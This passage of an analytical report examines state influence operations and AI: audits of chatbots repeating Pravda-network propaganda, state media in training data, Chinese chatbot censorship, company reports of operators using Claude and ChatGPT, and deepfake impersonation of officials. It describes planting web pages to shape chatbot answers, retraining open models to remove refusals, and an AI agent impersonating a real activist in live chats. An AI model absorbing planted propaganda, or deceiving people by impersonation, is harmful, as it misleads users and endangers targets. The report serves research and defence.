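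Each question was asked 32 times, so the 21 failures may come from only a few questions. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and coding rules, which is fair because nobody can repeat the test without them. Their other criticism, that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false, is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate category for debunked stories.

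None of the questions about widely debunked claims produced a Pravda citation, so Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations that did appear to data voids rather than grooming. They argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But copying everything would also make sense for a sender who can't predict what people will ask. The network's output fills voids, and these citations can't show whether its owners intended that. They also show little about training data, because they came from live search.

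### Why later audits still disagree

In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that assesses disinformation risks online, reported a much higher figure in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*. GDI built its questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated these claims in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

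GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot named its source and warned that it was unconfirmed. When asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude quoted the Russian Defence Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, as a careful newspaper might have done. Over eight attempts at the same question, Mistral once simply answered yes and another time said there was no evidence of a Russian capture.

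Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. Those answers make up about 20% of all 128 for Claude (0.70 × 0.28) and 34% for Mistral (0.71 × 0.48). These figures are closer to what Alyukov and colleagues counted as failure, and much of the remaining gap probably comes from GDI's choice of questions, which all concerned data voids.

Two other audits used different measures. For *Talking points* (2025), Maristany de las Casas and colleagues at ISD asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. According to the Odessa Journal, about 18% of answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources, with just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for manipulative ones. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods.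 The chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of each story, so these were probably not the topics with the least reliable information online.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 Pravda stories, ten chatbots | Repeats the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, three of them on widely debunked claims, four chatbots | Confirms the claim | 5% |
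| Maristany de las Casas | 300 questions on the war in Ukraine, four chatbots | Cites a Russian state or pro-Kremlin source | 18% |
| NPR | 30 questions on 15 stories, six chatbots | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| GDI | Questions built on data voids, two chatbots | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| GDI, same answers | As above | Presents the claim as true | 20% and 34% |

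These rates don't show how often ordinary users see propaganda, because the auditors chose questions likely to produce it. Suppose one in a thousand questions about politics falls into such a void, and the chatbot presents the false claim as true 20% of the time. Users would then see a false claim presented as true in one of every 5,000 answers to political questions. The figure of one in a thousand is invented, and only the companies that run the chatbots have the data to replace it.

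NPR also found that chatbots challenged falsehoods more often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results challenged them least often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not. The ISD figures suggest that far more Americans read AI search summaries than get news from chatbots.

### The false claim about James Talarico

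A case from the 2026 US midterm elections shows how quickly a new claim can reach AI answers. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that in 2024 spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate.

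The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the election. Reporters had not yet had time to publish a rebuttal, which left a data void. The question was also awkward because someone had accused Talarico, so "yes" was literally correct but badly misleading unless the answer added that the video was fake.

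Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, argues that chatbots gave the claim the authority of an answer and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The point about authority is plausible, since a voter who checks a doubtful video with a chatbot is using the chatbot as part of their filter, and its confirmation may persuade them more than the video did. No figures support the point about audience. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked chatbots about the claim, and most who did had probably already heard it. Brandt also notes that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident.

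### Bulgaria and "AI-enhanced reflexive control"

Jacob and Angelov's *AI-Enhanced Reflexive Control* (2025) applies Lefebvre's term to the Pravda network's work in Bulgaria. It defines the AI-enhanced version as automated, adaptive manipulation of a whole population, with "real-time optimization", in which people believe they are choosing independently.

The CIDOB-Sensika Disinformation Observatory's *Pravda Network Dashboard* covers what the network published from December 2024 to April 2025. More than 70% of the content appeared on several channels, and its themes moved from Russian military successes in winter to economic worries and national identity by spring. The dashboard calls this shift "reflexive control in action", but a network that reposts Russian media will change its themes whenever Russian media do. Aggregators also produce duplicates, so neither pattern shows that anyone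 modelled Bulgarian readers or adjusted messages to their reactions.

*Reflexive Control in the Age of AI* (2025), a summary by the American University in Bulgaria, reports that Bulgaria received 12.4 times as much disinformation as the Western European average. The comparison seems to be per person. Germany has about 13 times as many people as Bulgaria, so a network that published the same number of articles for each country would produce a similar ratio without singling Bulgaria out. The summary also mentions 643,000 analysed items, but Sensika's *The Data Behind the Russian “Pravda” Disinformation Network* shows that these covered 45 countries. Jacob and Angelov give their own sample as just over 1,000 posts.

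Most importantly, they name no decision that the sender wanted Bulgarians to make, and they measured no change in what Bulgarians believed or did. The campaign was certainly propaganda, but nothing published about it shows that it meets the longer definition of reflexive control. An election would be a better test because it involves a specific choice. DFRLab's *Kremlin-aligned actors targeted Bulgarian vote with EU interference claims* (2026) reports that the Pravda network and others spread claims about EU interference around Bulgaria's 2026 election and referred to the annulled vote in Romania. The effect of that campaign on votes is also unknown.

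### How states shape models

A government that controls its country's press already influences foreign models, whether it means to or not. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) searched a large public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents matched, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched.

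To test whether such text matters, Waight and colleagues trained the open model Llama 2 further on it. After 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Text added at the end of training may affect a model more than the same text scattered through the original collection, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how strong it is in commercial models. When annotators compared commercial models' answers without knowing which language each came from, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers were also more favourable to a government in its own language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and people who write under censorship may also praise their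 government without being told to.

The balance of sources may be getting worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the state-funded or state-run media in English web crawls came from outlets under state editorial control. The share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and the most recent increase happened because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers. However, state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. Small languages are more exposed, since state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones.

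China also regulates chatbots directly. Since 2023 its rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard calls for models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's and Meta's models. In September 2025, an evaluation by the US government, a rival of China's, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did.

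A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift, in models that interpret images, towards answering with the state's framing, which is harder to notice. Chinese origin doesn't mean a slant on every subject, though. In an Estonian test of 60 models on Russian propaganda, covered in The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came near the top, behind Anthropic's Claude models. (A Claude model did the scoring, which may have helped its relatives.)

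There is less evidence on Russian systems. The research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots, including Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Euronews (2026) reports that the group caught Alice censoring itself and found that the language of a question affected how likely the answer was to contain propaganda. Seven questions are too few to rank the chatbots.

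All these studies measured the chatbots' answers, not the effect on people who read them. The closest evidence on users comes from the persuasion experiments. Politically steered models shifted the views of voters who discussed an issue with them, but covert arguments in everyday conversations had almost no effect. The effect of a national chatbot with an occasional slant is probably closer to that of the covert arguments.

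Omission may work differently, because people can't argue with something they never hear. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free access to uncensored internet for 18 months. Access alone barely changed what they read or believed. Students whom the researchers also encouraged to visit foreign news sites learned more, became more critical of the government and kept reading after the encouragement ended. Users of a censored chatbot might likewise not look elsewhere unless prompted.

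A state loses some of this control abroad when its companies publish their models for anyone to download, because developers can retrain the models, though any they don't retrain keep their slant. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

### Excluding and citing sources

The obvious defence against planted material is to keep known propaganda sites out of a chatbot's training data and search results. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. For live search, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 matched answers to one.

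But the list didn't detectably change Claude's conclusions. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to tell whether the list made a difference. Perhaps other sites had already copied the claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that users add to posts on X. Any list is also soon out of date because the network keeps adding domains, as Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) points out.

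Exclusion has drawbacks even when it works. A chatbot that can't read Russian state media can't tell a user that a claim appears only there, and that warning was the most useful part of Claude's answer about Volnoye. Someone also has to decide which sites to ban. In the database that Li and colleagues used, the US agency behind Voice of America was reclassified as state-controlled in 2025, so a rule against all state-controlled outlets would remove Voice of America along with Russia's RT. Uyghur already has too few web pages, and the same rule would remove about 10% of them (17.8% × 58.5%).

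Mixing sources avoids some of these problems. When Li and colleagues had older models answer questions about disputed territories using state media from every claimant, the answers varied less between languages than when the models used only one side's media. But the answers were also less accurate by the study's measure, agreement with Wikipedia.

Citations let readers judge an answer for themselves, but only if readers check the sources and the sources support the answer. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so GDI had to work out its sources from the text. A citation can also make a bad source look respectable. Among the answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links that did not support the false claim, about a third presented the sites as one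 side of "conflicting reports".

A chatbot could also decline to answer when it finds only doubtful sources, but NewsGuard objects, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that refusals leave users uninformed. An answer like Claude's on Volnoye, which names the only source and states what is missing, avoids both problems. Publishing reliable reporting where little exists would help more, and according to research that NPR describes, fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But they can't help when a story like the one about Talarico first appears, because nobody has written them yet.

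## State operations that have used AI

Most public knowledge of how states use conversational AI comes from the companies that sell it, because they can read what operators ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account so far. It describes nine influence operations that used Anthropic's model, Claude, and that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Four served states: two served Russia, one served Iran and one served officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Private firms ran two, lone operators in Bangladesh and Kenya ran two, and the ninth came from an exiled Iranian opposition group.

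In the main cases, people chose the aims and usually supplied the talking points, then used AI for the tasks shown in the table. The table also includes two operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026. "None reported" means only that OpenAI described no such use.

| Operation | Profiling | Writing | Conversing | Distributing | Measuring the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state institutions | Target databases | Doctrine, plans, posts | None reported | Timing schemes | None reported |
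| Russian state-media desks | None reported | Articles, broadcast captions | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Data on opposition politicians | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | None reported | None reported | Scores for staff articles, not for audiences |
| UAE officials | Files on legislators and journalists | Reports, UN testimony | None reported | None reported | None reported |
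| Iranian opposition group | Psychological profiles | Posts, video avatars | Live chats as a real activist | Scheduled Instagram posts | Replies in the chats |
| Russia-linked "Burke Institute" | None reported | Promotional posts | Replies to Substack users | None reported | Summaries of Telegram channels |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Reported, with local models | Reported, with local models | None reported | None reported | Editing of status reports |

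### Plans, paperwork and news copy

The Iranian operators worked in or for three state propaganda institutions and used Claude largely for office work. One, at the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, produced ministry documents setting out a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Another group, working from a seminary in Mashhad, had dozens of activists rewrite the security services' public statements for personas with no visible link to those services. A third operation, at the Bina Cultural Observatory, attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel.

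Anthropic says this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office, which is probably true of the paperwork. But the plan called for twenty languages and the operators wrote in six, so the documents are better evidence of what Iran wanted to do than of what it did.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an individual linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without the model's help.

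In the Russian state-media cases, four people used Claude as a sub-editor. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles, which appeared on Telegram and on the state news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated the stories, so one source looked like several. The same editor spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's September 2025 parliamentary election, which her party won. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster used Claude to write captions and voice-over scripts, some of which went on air.

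The radio operation in the Central African Republic used AI to manage staff as well as to write. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, produced scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017. Anthropic links the operator to an influence unit that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have controlled since late 2023. Claude wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored the staff's articles and recommended whom to dismiss. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead.

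### Borrowed names

A message from an unknown sender has to get past the target's filter, so several operators borrowed a name the target might trust. One operator, which Anthropic links with high confidence to UAE officials, campaigned against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and against UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. It spread its material through about 300 fake influencer accounts. It also targeted decision-makers, compiling files on 18 members of the European Parliament and several journalists, and published reports under an identity copied from a human rights organisation. For two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, it wrote testimony that did not mention the UAE.

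The overview of Anthropic's report says the speakers delivered the testimony in a live session, but the case study says the company can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. Even if delegates heard it, there is no evidence that any government changed its position.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how a Russia-linked group invented the International Burke Institute, whose website claimed to be an expert community in Israel and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the site also listed at least three of the council's current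 and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

The operators used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the institute's site, reply to Substack users and draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI found that the articles on the site did not come from its models, so the council's article overstates ChatGPT's role when it says the operators used it to build the institute. Most of the deception consisted of copying other people's work, which does not require AI.

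Another operator, probably in Russia, had more success placing articles in the press than attracting followers on social media. OpenAI traced ChatGPT-written articles to the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but found no credible evidence that he exists. His name appears on 53 articles online, many of them on African news sites. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

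### Live conversations

Non-state actors ran the exposed operation closest to the theory of reflexive control. Anthropic attributes it to people aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic. At least four of them worked for media outlets of its political wing. They used an AI agent, a model that can operate software and keep notes between sessions, and told it that it was a particular real activist. The agent processed about 8,400 Telegram posts to learn his style, then held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know about the AI.

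The operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They used 51,944 messages from the conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. The impersonation accounts sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

This operation carried out most of the steps of reflexive control. The activist's name helped it get past each contact's filter, the profiles modelled the targets, the headline supplied false grounds, and every reply gave the operators feedback. But Anthropic does not name a decision the operators wanted a contact to make, or report any effect on what anyone did. The profiles may also have been no better than the digital twins, although these messages at least concerned the politics that interested the operators. The contacts faced a more immediate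 danger, since a file on an Iranian's opinions and arrests could lead to prison if the authorities got hold of it.

A China-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria as paid informants on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and checked the approach in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. The operator also used it to identify people who were under financial stress or had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, where the authorities could put pressure on the family. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Intelligence services have long recruited informants with money and threats, but AI let this operator try it without knowing the language.

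### Cheaper production and borrowed audiences

The best evidence on what AI changes comes from DCWeekly, an English-language site linked to Russian propaganda that began using a language model to rewrite articles. In a 2025 study, Morgan Wack and colleagues compared the site's articles from before and after the change. The site published more afterward, on a wider range of topics, and readers in an experiment found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

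Other cases fit that pattern. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. They attracted little visible interest. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concludes that AI sped up methods Iran already used. By early 2026, Google's threat analysts had not seen influence operators gain any breakthrough capability, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move to "industrial-scale" use of generative models, but the phrase also covers hacking and refers to volume rather than effect.

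Using AI to make content easily does not guarantee an audience. OpenAI (2025) reported that an operation that combined several AI tools to make videos had 172 followers on its main Africa-focused X account. ChatGPT also wrote seven tweets from one prompt for Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. That is a roughly 2,600-fold difference in views and a 700-fold difference in followers. The tweets were not identical, and some views may be fake, but the wording can hardly explain a gap of that size.

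The widest reach in Anthropic's report came from radio and television. The Central African operation got the highest score of the cases Anthropic rated, Category Four on the Breakout Scale, because a radio station broadcast its scripts every day, and it would have scored the same if people had written all the scripts.

Iran's wartime propaganda reached far more people, and much of it was open. Recorded Future cites an analysis that counted nearly a billion views in 50 days for the accounts of Iranian diplomats, who posted AI-made memes mocking President Trump. Their likes rose to 30 times the prewar level. The war must account for much of that, because people were looking for anything Iran said. Covert accounts usually find no audience, but the analysis company Cyabra counted over 40 million views for AI-made videos of American military funerals and distressed soldiers, spread by only 47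 fake accounts. That many views shouldn't be dismissed, even though they don't measure what people believed.

### Did anyone measure and correct course?

Operators often measure their work to impress their funders. In *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, Lyndell (2026) found from hacked correspondence that the Social Design Agency, the firm behind Doppelganger, had included even attempts to debunk its stories in a file for Russia's Presidential Administration. Lyndell also found that the agency's strategists used AI to identify each country's most sensitive issues, but the team had more failures than successes.

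One success listed in the file was a false story about a yacht for Ukraine's president, which Republican members of Congress repeated in late 2023. The story ran in English on DCWeekly, founded by John Mark Dougan, the American propagandist in Russia. In *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”*, Hock (2026) traces Dougan's funding to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a different body from the Social Design Agency. The agency may therefore have been taking credit for work that was partly someone else's.

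The first hashtag in the Chinese campaign against Takaichi was in awkward Japanese, but within weeks accounts were posting a more idiomatic version. Poor results may have prompted the correction, or a Japanese speaker may have noticed the mistake. The unit knew how its posts were doing overall. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

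OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another group of Chinese operators, probably working for a private company with provincial government clients, who posed as Americans worried that data centres were raising their electricity bills. A work report they uploaded recommended repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, though this doesn't show that anyone ran them. OpenAI found no sign that the posts spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

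Operators can also mismeasure their influence. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish firm, sold a platform for influencing Malaysian elections that divided voters among 222 constituencies and ran about a thousand fake accounts. Its dashboard tracked likes and views that those accounts had generated. A surveillance product that Anthropic stopped at the pilot stage came closer to providing useful feedback. It scored sentiment by nationality and recommended counter-messages, probably for government customers in the Gulf, but Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real people.

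Storm-2035, an Iranian network of fake accounts, switched from topics such as Scottish independence to defending Iran's government within 24 hours of the first American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. The network changed the subject quickly in reaction to the war rather than to its readers, and reacting to readers is a different skill.

At least one hacking group has automated the feedback loop that these influence operations lack. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it without human help. Software can read that signal directly, but an influence operation gets no such signal when a voter changes her mind, and the people who like or share a post often agreed with it already. Conversation gives an operator better information, but most of the operators in these cases were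 publishing posts and articles.

### The leaked Russian plans

Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, reviewed 73 planning documents that leaked in 2026 from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor. According to a plan for Germany, the project had created 200,000 web pages. The plan set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and "training" six AI platforms with them, a form of planted sourcing. Staff could meet both targets even if no chatbot's answers changed.

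VSquare reports that leaked files obtained by the news outlet Delfi Estonia also document the planning of an offline provocation in September 2025, in which men left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The operation took a few agents and a car, and it made national news.

The plans for Armenia come closest to a documented attempt at reflexive control of a public. OC Media's *Leaked Russian document outlines planned ‘anti-Pashinyan’ campaign ahead of Armenia elections* describes a Russian programme for 2026 that aimed to present the June parliamentary election as a vote of confidence in Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan personally. In Lefebvre's terms, the programme tried to give voters a goal, getting rid of one man, and leave them to work out from it how to vote. In April, the Social Design Agency proposed an Armenian copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian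 passages in its most-read pages.

The decision Russia wanted from voters is clear enough here, but they made a different one, and Pashinyan won decisively. DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) found that pro-Russian outlets and Telegram channels stepped up their activity but that Armenian media proved resilient. Russia may still have reduced his vote, though nobody has shown that it did. Opposition parties everywhere try to turn elections into a verdict on an unpopular leader, so the plan isn't evidence that the planners had studied Lefebvre.

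None of the operators quoted in these accounts uses the term "reflexive control". The Iranians wrote of "soft war", "cognitive warfare" and "explanatory jihad", while the Social Design Agency's staff called themselves "ideological troops" and "social architects". One Iranian operator wrote that cultural attachés ought "not to be the narrator, but the director". That describes hiding a source well, but it doesn't describe leading a target to a chosen decision. Meduza found an unpublished Russian government plan against extremism, approved in March 2025, that calls for using AI in propaganda.

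### American and allied programmes

Anthropic's nine cases include no American programme, but there is other evidence of US interest. In 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a pro-American network of fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, aimed at Central Asia and the Middle East. Meta linked it to people associated with the US military. The network attracted no more of an audience than its rivals did, and its tweets averaged about half a like each. In 2025, The Intercept published details of a US Special Operations Command list of technology it wanted to buy, which included AI agents for influencing foreign audiences. The list is not evidence that the command has used such agents.

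The evidence on Israel is stronger. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta removed accounts belonging to STOIC, a Tel Aviv firm that used ChatGPT to write posts about the war in Gaza. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the campaign, whose targets included American lawmakers. The ministry denied any involvement. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later described fake X accounts that urged Iranians to revolt. The accounts posted an apparently AI-made video of an attack on Tehran's Evin Prison while Israel was bombing it in June 2025. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or its contractor. The desired action was again clear, but no revolt followed.

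American companies publish most of the reports on AI misuse, so Western programmes are probably under-represented. Those companies have exposed US partners such as Israel and the UAE, and Meta exposed the US military's network. But if an agency runs a model on its own classified system, the company's investigators may be unable to see how it is used.

### How companies find an operation

Automated systems flag suspicious requests, and investigators then look for accounts that share infrastructure, templates or working habits. Outsiders often supply the first lead. Anthropic was tipped off about the radio operation by the research group All Eyes on Wagner, and about the Kenyan one by OpenAI. Some operators identify themselves. The Iranians mentioned their institutions and job titles in conversation, and their documents carried official footers. Investigators can also search the web for sentences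 the model wrote, and sometimes find the account that posted them.

An AI company can catch an operation while the operators are still writing their plans, which a social media platform usually can't. But the company can't see what happens to the material after it leaves its service. Operators may also use models from several companies, in which case each company sees only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' tools.

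Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't show how common such operations are. Careless operators are also easier to catch. The low audience figures are biased too, because Anthropic closed several operations before they had time to find readers. Their failure is weak evidence of how they would have done with another year. Companies also choose cases with their own interests in mind. For example, OpenAI's report on the Chinese data-centre campaign concerned attacks on its own industry and false claims about ChatGPT.

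Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. The rise in detected cases could reflect more operations, better detection or the general spread of AI tools.

### When operators run their own models

When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, the developer can't ban the operator or read the conversations, and the operator can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in one province, where 300 people worked on influence operations, had experimented with the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but the unit went ahead with its campaign against Takaichi even though ChatGPT had refused to help.

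The persuasion experiments suggest that an operator who switched to such models would lose little persuasiveness. But the Chinese operators who wrote about American data centres were still using ChatGPT in 2026, and OpenAI couldn't tell why. The reason may be convenience or better English.

Platforms can still find and remove an operation's accounts when its model is hidden. By the Chinese user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within days, without needing to know which model had written the posts. Hiding the model also doesn't prevent leaks, which supplied most of what outsiders know about GoLaxy and the Social Design Agency. But it would remove the early view of plans and drafts that made Anthropic's report possible.

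### Government monitoring

Governments can add intercepted communications and other intelligence to what companies see, but the United States has closed several of the offices that did so. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. That August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere. Supporters of the closures argued that the offices had encouraged platforms to censor Americans.

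European governments have kept their agencies that deal with foreign interference. France has Viginum, which detects foreign digital interference, and Sweden has its Psychological Defence Agency. The EU's diplomatic service also tracks foreign information manipulation. In May 2025 Viginum published an analysis of 77 operations by Storm-1516, the Russian group that later targeted James Talarico in Texas.

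Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. Regular reports would help outsiders follow an operation over time. But the companies now decide what to publish, and they can report only on their own customers.

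## Officials and their AI systems as targets

Leonenko, the Russian officer who described the commander's filter, also considered in 1995 how computers would affect reflexive control. According to Thomas, he thought they could hinder it by processing data quickly and accurately enough to expose a deception, but could also make it easier because they lack human intuition. He wanted Russian forces to target reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people. A decoy that returns the right echo shows up on radar as a tank, but a scout might wonder why it had left no tracks.

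Yugoslav forces exploited this weakness during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. They built decoy guns out of logs and truck wheels, and NATO pilots, who mostly flew high to avoid missiles, bombed some of them. Newsweek reported in 2000 that US Air Force investigators on the ground had found 14 destroyed tanks, although the Pentagon had first claimed about 120. NATO's review counted 93 successful strikes on tanks, and the Air Force disputed the magazine's account. The size of the error is therefore uncertain, and decoys probably explain only part of it.

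Thomas distinguishes the sensors, or "eyes, nose, and ears", from the "brain software" of the people who interpret their data. Language models now do some of that interpreting, so a state that wants to mislead an official can target them too. It could impersonate someone the official trusts, build a long relationship through an artificial persona, or distort the inputs to an AI system that summarises intelligence or recommends action. Of these methods, only impersonation has publicly documented cases involving senior officials.

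### Impersonating a colleague or counterpart

In September 2024 Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin joined a Zoom call, where the caller's face and voice matched Kuleba's, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The caller asked out-of-character questions about the coming US election and demanded to know whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department. Officials there told him the caller was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*.

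The Senate's security office thought the caller was probably trying to bait Cardin into commenting on a candidate. People briefed on the FBI's investigation told Punchbowl News (*Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*) that the Russian government could be responsible and that the aim may have been to record a powerful senator endorsing a major escalation. Kuleba blamed Russian pranksters. If either account is right, the impostor wanted a quotation to publicize and did not need to change American policy.

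Such hoaxes don't require AI. In 2018 someone posing as a Latvian diplomat tried to arrange a call between Senator Jeanne Shaheen and Latvia's foreign minister. In September 2023 two Russian pranksters reached Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, by posing as an African Union leader, and she told them that people were tired of the war in Ukraine. Her diplomatic adviser resigned after the pranksters published the recording. With AI, an impostor can also appear on camera as someone the target has met.

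The impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio had a different aim, probably to gain access to information or accounts, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under what looked like Rubio's official email address. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department warned all its embassies and consulates. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", as Lee (2025) reported in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*. The approach was still plausible because Rubio and other senior officials used Signal. That March they had accidentally added a journalist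 to a Signal group chat about strikes on Yemen.

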